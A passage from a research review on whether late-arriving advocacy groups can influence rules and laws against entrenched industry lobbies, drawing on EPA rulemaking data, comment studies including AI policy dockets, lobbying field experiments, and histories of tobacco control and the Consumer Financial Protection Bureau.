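|---|---|---|
| Deadline suits | Probably few or none | Probably most of the suits behind 66 rules |
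| Drafting, just under four years | 84 informal contacts per rule | 0.7 contacts per rule |
| Comment period, usually 60 to 90 days | 35 comments per rule | 2.4 comments per rule |
| Petitions and lawsuits after the final rule | 16 rules | 11 rules |

The two sides were closest at the last stage, when groups challenged rules through petitions or lawsuits. Of the 20 rules on which Wagner and colleagues found such a challenge, public-interest groups challenged 11, seven of them jointly with industry. But a group that waits until this stage may be unable to raise its objections in court. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that environmental groups had lost the right to raise several objections to an air-toxics rule because they had not made them in written comments.

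EPA later revised 63 of the 90 final rules, on average five times each. It made most of these revisions without taking comments again.

The pattern suggests that the environmental groups' one early success, winning court-ordered deadlines, may have worked against them, because a deadline leaves agency staff less time to check what companies tell them. Wagner and colleagues think that groups that force a quick start and then stay away from the drafting could end up with weaker rules. They did not test this, and many of these industries would otherwise have gone years without a rule.

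### Whether early contact changes the draft

The gap between 84 contacts and 0.7 shows who had access. It is harder to establish whether that access changed the drafts, because companies were usually talking to EPA before a first draft existed, so there is no earlier version to compare with the proposal.

The best evidence comes from more than 40 interviews with EPA staff and lobbyists. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese conducted them for an unpublished dissertation, which Wagner and colleagues quote. One corporate official said he led a nine-month effort to write a complete regulation, with technical data, based on his company's operating practices. The 300-page document reached EPA before the agency had really started on the rule, and he thought it had "a tremendous impact". An EPA official said that staff sought out companies early because otherwise the staff would write ridiculous rules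 for processes they did not understand.

The lobbyist has reason to exaggerate his effect, but the EPA official's account supports his. The same contacts could also work against an industry. Under this law, the cleanest plants' results set the limit for all the others, so a company that supplied good data might be helping EPA write a stricter rule for its competitors. Counts of contacts therefore cannot show whether a company weakened a limit or helped EPA set it.

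Early contact might also stop an agency from proposing a rule at all. This was nearly impossible in the air-toxics programme, because Congress had ordered the rules and the courts were enforcing the deadlines. But an agency that is free to choose its subjects can drop one without opening a docket, so dockets, like samples of live disputes, omit the rules that an industry prevented.

### What changes after the comments arrive

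The comment period is easier to study, because the agency publishes a proposed rule before it and a final rule after it. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. In this sample, business sent 57 per cent of the comments and public-interest groups sent 6 per cent.

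The air-toxics rules show a similar result. On the average rule, EPA listed 22 significant issues that commenters had raised and made changes on 13. Of those changes, 83 per cent weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen it.

These averages imply that a typical rule drew about 16 requests to weaken it and 6 to strengthen it, of which EPA granted about 11 and 2. Had EPA granted both kinds at the same rate, 73 per cent of the changes would still have weakened the rule. So most of the imbalance came from who asked, and a smaller part from how EPA treated the requests. That is fairly good news for a newcomer, because it can influence who makes requests.

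This calculation relies on coding that was poor in places. Law students sorted the changes, and for those that favoured public-interest groups, two coders' agreement fell as low as 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The coders also could not reliably tell a large change from a small one. Wagner and colleagues assumed that every weakening change was a response to industry, but they raise the possibility that EPA proposed stricter rules than it expected to end up with, in which case some of the weakening was a concession planned from the start.

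Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56), but so did rules with more public-interest comments, even though environmental groups presumably weren't asking for those changes. This is because big, contentious rules attract more comments from everyone and contain more to change.

The political scientist Marissa Golden found less sign of a bias towards business in a 1998 study of eight rules. The agencies made few major changes, and those they made tended to favour commenters who supported the proposal over its critics. Eight rules are weak evidence, but they suggest that agencies treat a published draft rather like a status quo. If so, the groups that helped to write the draft have the advantage in the comment period, and in the air-toxics programme these were seldom public-interest groups.

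Later work has found business influence at other agencies and stages. *Comments That Count* (2026) examines corporate-governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Letters from listed companies were more likely than other letters to be cited in the final rule and to be followed by material changes in the direction the companies wanted, especially when the letters favoured management.

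Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office reviewed. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied during the review, while lobbying by public-interest groups alone had no such effect. However, business groups may lobby mainly when they expect to succeed.

*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention to the agency. Attention from the president did not have this effect. A late-entering advocacy group that gets a few legislators interested in an obscure rule may therefore reduce the industry's influence, but it would probably reduce its own as well.

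### When an agency cites a comment and changes nothing

Several findings suggest that agencies don't simply do what business asks. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text (reported in Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that an agency answers the groups most likely to sue so that it can show a court it considered their arguments and still keep the rule it wanted.

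A comment that supports the draft gives the agency something to cite and nothing to change, so the two-thirds of comments that led to no change did not necessarily fail. The rate also depends on what one counts. EPA made changes on 59 per cent of the issues it listed as significant in the air-toxics rules. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, which covers rules with a large economic impact, found changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when the commenter wanted a substantive change. Legal objections drew the most detailed replies but rarely altered policy.

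So a citation in a final rule does not show that an advocacy group influenced the rule. Love's result also weakens any study that measures influence by citations alone. *Comments That Count* avoids this problem by looking at changes to the rules as well.

Rachel Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Few officials would admit in a survey that they had given way to pressure, so their answers are better evidence of what they found useful than of what influenced them. The answers fit the law, though, because a comment with data is harder to dismiss in court than a statement of opinion.

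A rule may move towards business after business comments because of capture, or because the comments were right. Some of the requirements that EPA removed may have been unworkable, but a count of changes cannot show how many.

### Letters by the thousand

Groups that lack money often try to compensate by asking many supporters to send the agency a prepared letter. Steven Balla and colleagues found that these mass campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. The agency's legal duty to respond to comments explains much of this, since ten thousand copies of one letter raise the same points as a single copy, and the agency can answer them all in one paragraph. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent enormous comments that seemed designed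 to fill the record for later litigation.

Campaigns might still work indirectly, by getting legislators to write to the agency. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns in rulemaking, finds that coalitions do better when they mobilise more members of Congress. But those members side disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public-interest coalitions run most of the campaigns. *Policy Influence* also notes that groups may decide whether to mobilise the public based on how likely they think they are to win. If they mobilise it mainly when they expect to lose, campaigns will look less effective than they are.

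Public attention is also very uneven. *Public Pressure*, a companion study, finds that campaigns concentrate on the small share of policies that the organisers care about. Most commenters supported draft policies under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which reflects the organisers' politics. An official who knows this learns little from the number of letters. A campaign may still bring in members and donations for the group, which would be a reason to run it even if the agency ignores it.

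### Who supplies the evidence on AI

Federal agencies have asked for comments on AI many times, so the same questions now arise over AI policy. Tran and colleagues collected 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each dealt mainly with AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters and files without readable text, which left 2,664. Individuals had sent about 80 per cent of the 10,452 short comments. The remaining sample therefore represents people and organisations that wrote at length, and provides little evidence about public opinion.

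A language model then extracted the citations from each comment, and the researchers checked it against 101 comments that they had marked by hand. They compared the number of citations in comments of equal length. Their estimates imply roughly these numbers for a comment of typical length:

| Commenter | Citations |
|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
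| Government body | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 |
| University | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society organisations at more than three times. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that AI companies win by supplying more information than anyone else can.

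However, the finding applies to individual companies, not the whole industry, because the study counts trade associations separately. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Companies may leave arguments that cite sources to their associations and use their own comments to describe their experience.

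Counting citations also misses other kinds of evidence, such as a company's unpublished results from testing its own model, which an agency may have no other way to get. In the air-toxics rules, industry's advantage lay in this kind of information. So the study shows that non-business groups do more to document their claims, but not which side gives agencies more new information.

Tran and colleagues go further and call civil society organisations "honest brokers", meaning advisers who widen the range of options instead of promoting one, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a group can cite many kinds of source and still choose only those that agree with it, and the data do not record which policies a comment recommends. The study's self-citation figures are another reason for caution. Of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and 13 of those 38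 were civil society organisations, more than from any other category.

The study does not measure influence, because many of the notices have not led to a regulation. Advocates have submitted a lot of research to AI dockets, but there are almost no final regulations yet that could show its effect. Love's results for other rules suggest that agencies would acknowledge much of this evidence without acting on it.

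### Consultations in three countries

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The 2024 American consultation covered models whose developers publish the trained parameters (weights) for anyone to use. The Australian one covered responsible AI in general, and the Colombian one covered a plan for ethical adoption.

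| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 326 | 510 (447 published) | 73 |
| Individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Companies | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Universities and research bodies | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| Non-profit and civil society groups | 5% | 14% | 4% |

They conclude that the three governments did little to reach a wider public and gave no clear sign of having used the responses they received. They emphasize that less than 1 per cent of each population responded. But 1 per cent is a very demanding standard, since in the United States it would mean more than three million people, and the evidence on mass campaigns suggests that three million letters would not have changed much.

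The small numbers matter more for organised groups. Only 17 non-profit organisations answered the American request, along with 30 companies and 9 trade associations, even though it concerned one of the most disputed questions in AI policy. An expert group that commented was one of a few dozen organisations, so its comment was unlikely to be overlooked.

Australia also held roundtables with about 200 participants, including 64 who met ministers. The government did not publish their names. As with the drafting stage at EPA, the public can see the written record but not the conversations that may have mattered more.

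### What a small expert group can still get

A group that first appears in the comment period has usually missed the years in which the agency chose its data, categories and starting figures. Even a better comment will not reopen those choices, because a change that large would force the agency to publish a new proposal. Wagner and colleagues offer this as one possible reason EPA turned down more of the requests to strengthen its rules than of the requests to weaken them. Adding a requirement is more likely to surprise people than deleting one, so the procedure puts late entrants who want more regulation at a disadvantage that those who want less don't face.

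Such a group can still affect details. If the estimates above are roughly right, EPA granted about two in five of the significant requests to strengthen a rule, and half the rules drew no comments from public-interest groups. A technically competent newcomer would often have been the only one to comment. It might also have found allies in the state regulators, who had been in touch with EPA during the drafting. In a sample of 35 rules, the states that took a clear position mostly argued for more protection, though they were often divided.

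Commenting also protects the right to sue. Governing for Impact's *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026) is a guide to writing comments mainly to support a legal challenge to the final rule. A small group can write one in the last week of the comment period. Even if the agency rejects every point, the group or its allies can use the recorded objections in court. But a lawsuit costs far more than a comment, and a court that strikes down a weak rule may leave no rule in its place.

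Advocacy groups working on AI may be less late than they think. Many of the federal notices on AI have been requests for information, which an agency issues before it has drafted a rule or even decided to write one. A group that answers is lobbying at the stage when EPA was talking to the boat builders and almost nobody else. But it has less legal leverage then, because an agency must respond to comments when it issues a rule but can read the answers to a request for information and do nothing.

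## Field experiments on access and persuasion

A company may write to an agency or ask a Commissioner for a meeting mainly when it expects to succeed, so lobbying records can't fully separate influence from good judgment about when to lobby. Field experiments can, because researchers randomly choose which officials a real group contacts or what it tells them. With enough officials, the two sets will be about equally sympathetic and equally exposed to other lobbying, so a later difference between them most likely comes from the contact or the message.

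No experiment measures a head start directly, because researchers can randomise an email, a phone call or a dinner invitation but not ten years of contacts with a committee. Most trials also concern one or a few bills over a short period. Opponents have little time to respond, so the results mostly leave out the counter-mobilisation that contest models predict.

### Whether donors get better meetings

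In 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal American group with about 3.5 million members, sought co-sponsors in Congress for a bill banning a chemical. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) used this campaign to test how congressional offices treat donors. In each of 191 districts, about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns agreed to meet with their representative's office. All the representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet co-sponsored the bill.

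The researchers grouped similar offices in threes. In each group, one randomly chosen office received a request from "local campaign donors", while the other two received the same request from "local constituents". The emails did not say which campaigns the donors had supported.

| Most senior person the group met | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
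| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor groups got only slightly more meetings than the constituent groups, a difference chance could explain, but they met more senior people. Eight of the 64 donor groups met a member or chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 constituent groups. At the constituent groups' rate, the donor groups would have had one or two such meetings, so the finding rests on six or seven extra ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but its true size is very uncertain.

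Better access had no visible effect on the bill. Only nine representatives signed on to it during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and some of the nine had never answered the meeting request. Congress never voted on the bill.

A new group could quickly copy the wording of the email, but it would also need the donors. CREDO recruited roughly 2,300 donors across 191 districts. A group funded by a few large grants has no comparable donor base, however much money it has.

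Constituents who are not donors can also help a group get a reply. *Getting a High Heel in the Door* (2020) reports an experiment in which an organisation working on women's issues asked state legislators for meetings. Female legislators were twice as likely as male legislators to respond to a simple request. Men were twice as likely to respond when the request signalled that constituents had mobilised.

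### Messages from voters

In a study published in 2009, the political scientist Daniel Bergan tested an email campaign in New Hampshire. Volunteers sent about three emails each to randomly chosen state legislators before a vote on a bill. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, these legislators were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those who received no emails. Bergan suggests that phone calls might work even better, because legislators say they pay more attention to calls. His conclusion is reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009).

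Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested phone calls in Michigan, where a bill would have required every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. Callers for a non-profit health alliance rang households in randomly chosen districts, described a pupil who had killed himself after an assault, and offered to connect the listener to their legislator for free. Each legislator in these districts was meant to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Legislators in the targeted districts were about 12 points more likely to vote for the bill. A summary for a general audience, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015), reports that the effect does not depend on party, gender or how competitive the seat was. However, a trial in one legislature could detect only large differences between such groups.

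The two trials took place in different states and concerned different bills, so the 12 points do not show that calls work less well than emails. The Michigan campaign also faced little competition. One conservative Christian group opposed the bill, and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights, but few others campaigned on it.

The most useful detail for a late entrant is that the callers rang ordinary households, so the alliance did not need a large membership of its own. A group with money and no members could have run the same campaign. A legislator also has more reason than an agency to care how many people get in touch, because those people can vote against her.

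An advocacy group can also tell legislators what their voters think. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

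The true effect may have been larger, because legislators who received the results may have shared them with colleagues who had not. If this changed the colleagues' votes too, it would narrow the measured gap between the two groups. A reanalysis that allowed for this put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, later corrected a coding error affecting two of the reanalysis's figures, so the larger estimate is less secure than the original finding.

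Polling of this kind moves votes towards public opinion, so a group with a popular proposal gains from it, while a group whose proposal is unpopular in many districts may lose votes. The group also has to get legislators to look at the polling. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) reports another field experiment, in which most state legislators were not interested in learning what the public thought.

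In one experiment, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices to test how to get attention for AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others described the organisation. Stories drew as much attention as expert information, measured by clicks on links and attendance at a webinar, which is encouraging for a group without much technical staff. The experiment did not measure support for any law.

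### When the information comes from a lobbyist

Professional lobbyists spend much of their time supplying facts about bills. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether this changes legislators' public positions. They ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two states and found no effect in any of them.

In a field experiment in a southern state, the lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and interviewed its members on his own television show. He met in person with 22 of the 24 legislators randomly assigned to him and briefed each on four of 16 bills to help veterans. A legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators. Co-sponsorship was 16.3 per cent without a briefing, 13.5 per cent after a briefing from the veteran and 26.7 per cent after one from the staffer.

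Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates, but the evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. By chance, the staffer was assigned two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this reduces the staffer's estimated effect from about ten points to four, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could be zero. An experiment with the same staffer the year before found a gain of about five points, which makes a real effect more likely. The veteran's result is more precise and rules out a gain of much more than three points.

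The other three experiments took place in a northern state between 2016 and 2018. Lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators' offices and asked the legislators to tweet their support for education programmes. In the first two trials everyone got this request, and a random half also got a one-page research report on the programme. In the first trial, 1.4 per cent of those with the report tweeted support, compared with 2.9 per cent of those without it. In the second, the figures were 2.4 and 3.4 per cent. In the third trial only half the legislators heard from the lobbyist, and nobody in either half tweeted.

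The same lobbyist repeated the trial a year later, so random assignment gave some legislators an extra year of his reports. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to randomising a head start. Support was 2.4 per cent among legislators who never got a report, 3.2 per cent among those who got one in only one of the years, and 1.2 per cent among those who got one in both. Each figure is based on only one to three tweets, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether longer contact helps.

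All three lobbyists were well connected, so a newcomer's lack of contacts does not explain the null results. The results suggest that an information sheet achieves little at this stage, whoever sends it, because the bills were already written and some were close to a final vote. An established lobby may still have influence earlier, or over the most powerful legislators. In two of the northern trials, the researchers had to leave out party leaders, or leaders and key committee members. One lobbyist insisted on contacting the leaders himself and would not let them be randomly assigned.

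Lobbying over dinner had a very different result. In *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm randomly divided California's legislators into thirds. It asked one third for a meeting in their offices, invited another third to a restaurant, and left the rest alone. At every meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to publicly support the same policy on social media. Support was more than 25 points higher in the restaurant group than in either of the others, according to the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*.

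Camp and colleagues put the effect in the same study at 12 points. The 25-point figure may count only legislators who accepted the invitation. If about half had accepted, a 25-point gain among them would average about 12 points across everyone invited. But acceptance was quite high, according to the summary, so this may not fully explain the gap. In both accounts, office meetings achieved little. Dinner worked best on legislators who were already close to the group's position, which fits the theory that lobbying mostly helps allies to act.

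### Why the results differ

| Tactic | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Describing visitors as donors | Meeting with a senior official | 13 points |
| About three emails from volunteers | Vote | 20 points |
| Phone calls from constituents | Vote | 12 points |
| District polling | Vote in line with constituents | Large |
| Restaurant meeting | Public statement | 12 or more than 25 points |
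| Lobbyist's briefing or report | Co-sponsorship or tweet | None found |

Neither the type of outcome nor conflict over the issue explains the pattern. Votes should be harder to change than tweets, yet the votes changed and the tweets in the college lobbyists' experiment did not. No one else was lobbying on the veterans' bills, and there was little rival campaigning on the anti-bullying bill, but only the anti-bullying campaign had an effect.

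The best explanation is who was speaking. A legislator can learn something about her own re-election from voters' calls, emails and survey answers, whereas a lobbyist's fact sheet comes from someone whose aim she already knows. A 2020 experiment by Yan, described by Camp and colleagues, compared constituents and lobbyists more directly. Calls from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. The California dinners are an exception, since a lobbyist did the talking there too.

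The positive effects reported are probably overestimates. Legislators hear from parties, donors, reporters and many other groups. If a few emails, a poll and a meal could each reliably shift 10 or 20 per cent of legislators, positions would swing constantly. Small experiments also tend to overestimate effects, because a modest effect reaches statistical significance only when chance inflates the estimate.

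None of these results shows what a phone campaign would do against a well-funded opponent running its own. Party conflict could also reduce a campaign's effect, because once legislators take their position from their party, callers have fewer undecided legislators to persuade. Schiff (2025) surveyed 129 state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* because AI policy had looked bipartisan but seemed likely to become less so.

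### What a new group can buy

Within a few months, a new group with enough money could hire callers, pay for district polls and retain a lobbying firm with access to legislators. Of these, constituent calls have the best evidence of changing votes. They suit a group with a clear request, a bill close to a vote and public support. But an industry can buy the same services, so the group's advantage may last only until the industry responds.

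The experiments do not show that money can quickly buy trust, or influence over committee leaders and the text of a bill. A group could test the effect of its own delay by randomly choosing which newly elected legislators to start visiting this year and which next year. If the early visits made no difference to later co-sponsorship or votes, the group would have less reason to worry about a year's delay. But this would test only the group's own timing, since all the legislators would still be hearing from much longer-established lobbyists.

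## Case histories of late challengers to an industry

A field experiment follows legislators for a few weeks, but a contest between an industry and its challengers can last for decades. Histories of single contests cover the whole period. Their main weakness is that people prefer to write about challengers who won. If ten of 100 late entrants succeed against an industry, and historians write about nine of the ten winners and nine of the 90 losers, half of the histories describe victories, although the success rate is one in ten.

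The four American cases below are all famous, so the number of successes among them cannot be used to estimate a newcomer's chances. They are more useful for ruling out explanations. The campaign for the climate bill of 2009 and 2010 failed, so any advantage it shared with the successful campaigns cannot have been enough by itself for them to win. For each case, the comparison covers how late the challengers were, what each side could spend, how much influence the industry already had, what event or change of venue intervened, and what was left ten years later.

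### Tobacco control

In the early 1970s a few Californians began to argue that nobody should have to breathe other people's cigarette smoke. The cigarette companies already had a strong position in Congress. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress responded with a law that required a warning on cigarette packets but barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) counts the law as a long-term victory for the companies, which could also point to the warnings when smokers sued them. Between 1967 and 1986, the industry defeated 37 bills to raise the cigarette tax in California.

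*Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000) covers the Californian part of the story, drawing on interviews and the tobacco companies' own documents. Stanton Glantz helped run several of the campaigns it describes, so its figures for money and votes are more reliable than its judgments about tactics.

The campaigners started with leaflets and a handful of members, and the big health charities gave them little help. In 1977 they persuaded Berkeley's city council to require nonsmoking sections in restaurants. A similar statewide bill died in committee, so they turned to the ballot initiative, which lets Californians pass a law by popular vote.

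| Vote | Campaigners spent (dollars) | Industry spent (dollars) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1978 | 633,000 | 6.4 million | Lost, 46% to 54% |
| California, 1980 | 708,000 | 2.7 million | Lost, 46% to 54% |
| San Francisco, 1983 | About 125,000 | Over 1 million | Won by 1,259 votes |

Early polls in 1978 showed voters three to one in favour of the proposed law. The industry's pollster then asked people how they would vote if it cost taxpayers various amounts. Support was 71 per cent at a cost of $500,000, but only 41 per cent at $20 million. The industry's consultants later estimated the cost at $43 million, nearly half of which came from an arithmetic mistake. They had taken the square root of 207 million to be 14.4 million instead of 14.4 thousand, so their figure for no-smoking signs was a thousand times too high.

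The campaigners found the mistake and held two press conferences about it, but few of the reporters understood square roots, and the advertisements continued. A Philip Morris executive later called the error "irrelevant", because campaigners who argue about the size of a cost have already lost. The campaigners were a small group with better facts than their opponent but no way to get them to 11 million voters.

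The industry had good reason to spend so much. An executive at the tobacco company Brown and Williamson calculated that if the law led each Californian smoker to smoke one fewer cigarette a day, the companies would lose $5.9 million after tax in the first year. A successful campaign would therefore pay for itself in about a year.

The industry outspent the campaigners by about ten to one in 1978, four to one in 1980 and eight to one in 1983, yet the campaigners won only in 1983. San Francisco's electorate that year was much smaller, at 380,000 registered voters, so the campaigners' $125,000 came to 33 cents a voter, compared with 6 cents in 1980. The industry's spending rose even more steeply, from about 25 cents a voter to $2.75, but it lost. This suggests that a campaign needs enough money to be heard and that extra advertising beyond that achieves less. But the margin was only 1,259 votes,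 so many other things could have decided the result. Ten of the 11 members of the city's governing board supported the measure, for example, and the campaigners had learned to make the industry's outside money their main theme.

The anti-smoking campaigners had also changed their strategy after 1980, and now worked on one city council at a time. Council members knew the local campaigners as neighbours and voters, while the companies had to send outsiders. By October 1988, 158 cities and counties in California and 289 nationwide had workplace smoking ordinances. The industry's trade association wrote in a 1992 memo that it had become "physically impossible" to attend all the hearings, according to *An Inside Look at Battles of Big Tobacco* (1998), in the Los Angeles Times. Memos like this are unusually good evidence of what an established lobby feared, because they weren't meant for the public,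 though the people who wrote them may have exaggerated the threat to get a larger budget.

Local groups also gained funding. In 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, an environmental lobbyist's idea, despite the 26 million dollars the industry spent against it. The initiative raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a packet and put part of the proceeds into tobacco control. The state's spending on tobacco control rose from almost nothing to more than 100 million dollars a year. Within days, the industry began working to divert the money, and two successive governors shifted some of it to other health programmes. The health campaigners also faced opposition from a former ally, the state's doctors' association, which wanted the money for medical care.

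The tobacco industry's most effective response to local laws was preemption. Companies asked state legislatures, where they had more influence, to bar cities from passing stricter laws. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman et al., 2025) dates these efforts to 1985. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb et al., 2012) counted 18 states with preemption laws at the end of 2001 and 12 at the end of 2011. Delaware was the first to repeal its law, in 2002. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption* used a broader count and found that 23 states still had some form of tobacco preemption in March 2018.

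In 2001, states with preemption had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances and other states had 81, though the numbers vary so much between states that chance could explain the gap. Mowery and colleagues add that the industry often introduced preemption bills soon after a state's first local ordinances, so the two groups of states probably differed beforehand. Chakraborty and colleagues used a better test, following the same states from 1999 to 2021, and found less local activity while preemption was in force. In Illinois, for instance, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption and 27 did so after its repeal.

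In 1994 California adopted a statewide ban on workplace smoking. Philip Morris led an attempt to overturn it with a ballot initiative that would also have preempted local rules. Macdonald, Aguinaga and Glantz (1997), in *The defeat of Philip Morris' 'California Uniform Tobacco Control Act'*, write that the companies nearly succeeded by presenting the measure as a protection for children and nonsmokers. The companies spent almost 20 million dollars on the initiative, but it failed badly after health groups publicised who was paying for it.

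In the 1990s the contest moved to the courts, where state attorneys general sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts that the companies settled with 46 states in 1998 and agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years. Minnesota's suit had meanwhile forced them to hand over about 33 million pages of internal papers, which showed that they had known for decades that nicotine was addictive and had hidden it. Volunteers could never have obtained these papers by lobbying. After their release, few politicians could accept the industry's scientific claims on trust.

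Federal regulation still took another decade. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* notes that a version of the eventual law failed in 2004. Congress did not pass the law until June 2009, after health organisations had reached a compromise with Philip Morris. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained authority over tobacco products, and states and cities could regulate cigarette advertising for the first time in 44 years. In return, the agency may not ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine. The ban on flavours exempted menthol, and states may not set their own product standards.

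Glantz and colleagues complain that the health groups settled these terms when Republicans looked likely to stay in power and didn't reopen them after the 2008 election. They may be right, but a stronger bill could have failed, as the 2004 one did. The act did require large pictorial warnings, but a court struck down the first set in 2012, the FDA issued a new set in 2020, and lawsuits were still delaying it in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

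The local smoking laws lasted best. Ten years after the San Francisco vote, Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Jose also had strict rules, and the statewide ban followed within months. But the tobacco companies could still win an expensive statewide vote. In 2012 they and their allies spent 47.7 million dollars opposing a further cigarette tax of a dollar a packet, and Californians rejected it by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent.

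### Consumer finance after the 2008 crisis

In 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a new agency to check the safety of mortgages and credit cards, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission already did for toasters. Banks had by then dealt with Congress and their own regulators for more than a century. Several bank regulators shared responsibility for protecting borrowers, but each put other duties first. The proposal had little chance in Congress until the financial crisis of the following year.

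Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of about 200 consumer, labour and civil-rights organisations, formed in 2009 to press for stricter financial rules. Many of its members had already lobbied in Washington for decades. Its budget was a few million dollars at most. Finance, insurance and property companies spent more than 400 million dollars a year on federal lobbying, though nobody can say how much of that went towards these rules.

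The reformers had the administration's support, which mattered more than money in those disputes. The banks had lost much of their standing because taxpayers had just rescued them. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with exactly the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

Getting those votes required concessions. The bureau does not examine banks with assets of 10 billion dollars or less, and it has no authority over most car dealers. Small banks and car dealers operate in every congressional district, so exempting them removed some of the most persuasive opponents. Other regulators can also veto the bureau's rules by a two-thirds majority. To protect the bureau from future Congresses, the act funded it directly through the Federal Reserve and let the president dismiss its director only for cause.

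The fight then moved to how the bureau would use its powers. In 2011, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any director until Congress weakened the bureau, and the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013. In January 2013, the bureau issued a rule requiring lenders to check that borrowers could repay their mortgages. Lenders wanted complete legal protection for loans that met the rule's standard, while consumer groups wanted borrowers to keep the right to challenge those loans. The bureau gave lenders complete protection on ordinary loans and partial protection on expensive ones. The result was fairly even, although the coalition was new and faced lawyers who had worked on mortgage rules all their careers.

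Some later rules did not survive a change of government. In 2017 the bureau gave customers the right to join class actions against their banks, but Congress cancelled the rule within months, with the vice-president breaking a tie in the Senate. The bureau, under new leadership, withdrew the main part of its payday-lending rule in 2020.

After ten years, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was still operating, but some of its rules were gone. In June 2020 the Supreme Court had also removed one of its two protections by ruling that the president could dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 an acting director told the staff to stop nearly all work. In April the administration tried to dismiss almost nine in ten of them, but lawsuits delayed the dismissals. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half.

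At the start of 2026 the bureau still existed in law. Its acting director had again asked the Federal Reserve for money after a judge rejected the administration's claim that the Fed had none it could lawfully provide. But the bureau had dropped many of its lawsuits and withdrawn dozens of guidance documents. The reformers had succeeded by the ten-year test, but five years later they had lost most of what the agency did, although the statute remained.

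### Privacy in California

Technology and telephone companies were an established lobby in California, and in 2017 they stopped a state bill that would have limited what internet providers could do with customers' data. By then Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer with no background in privacy, was preparing a ballot initiative on the subject with a few associates. His group was new and tiny, but he spent more than $3 million, mostly on collecting signatures. He submitted about 629,000 signatures when he needed about 366,000.

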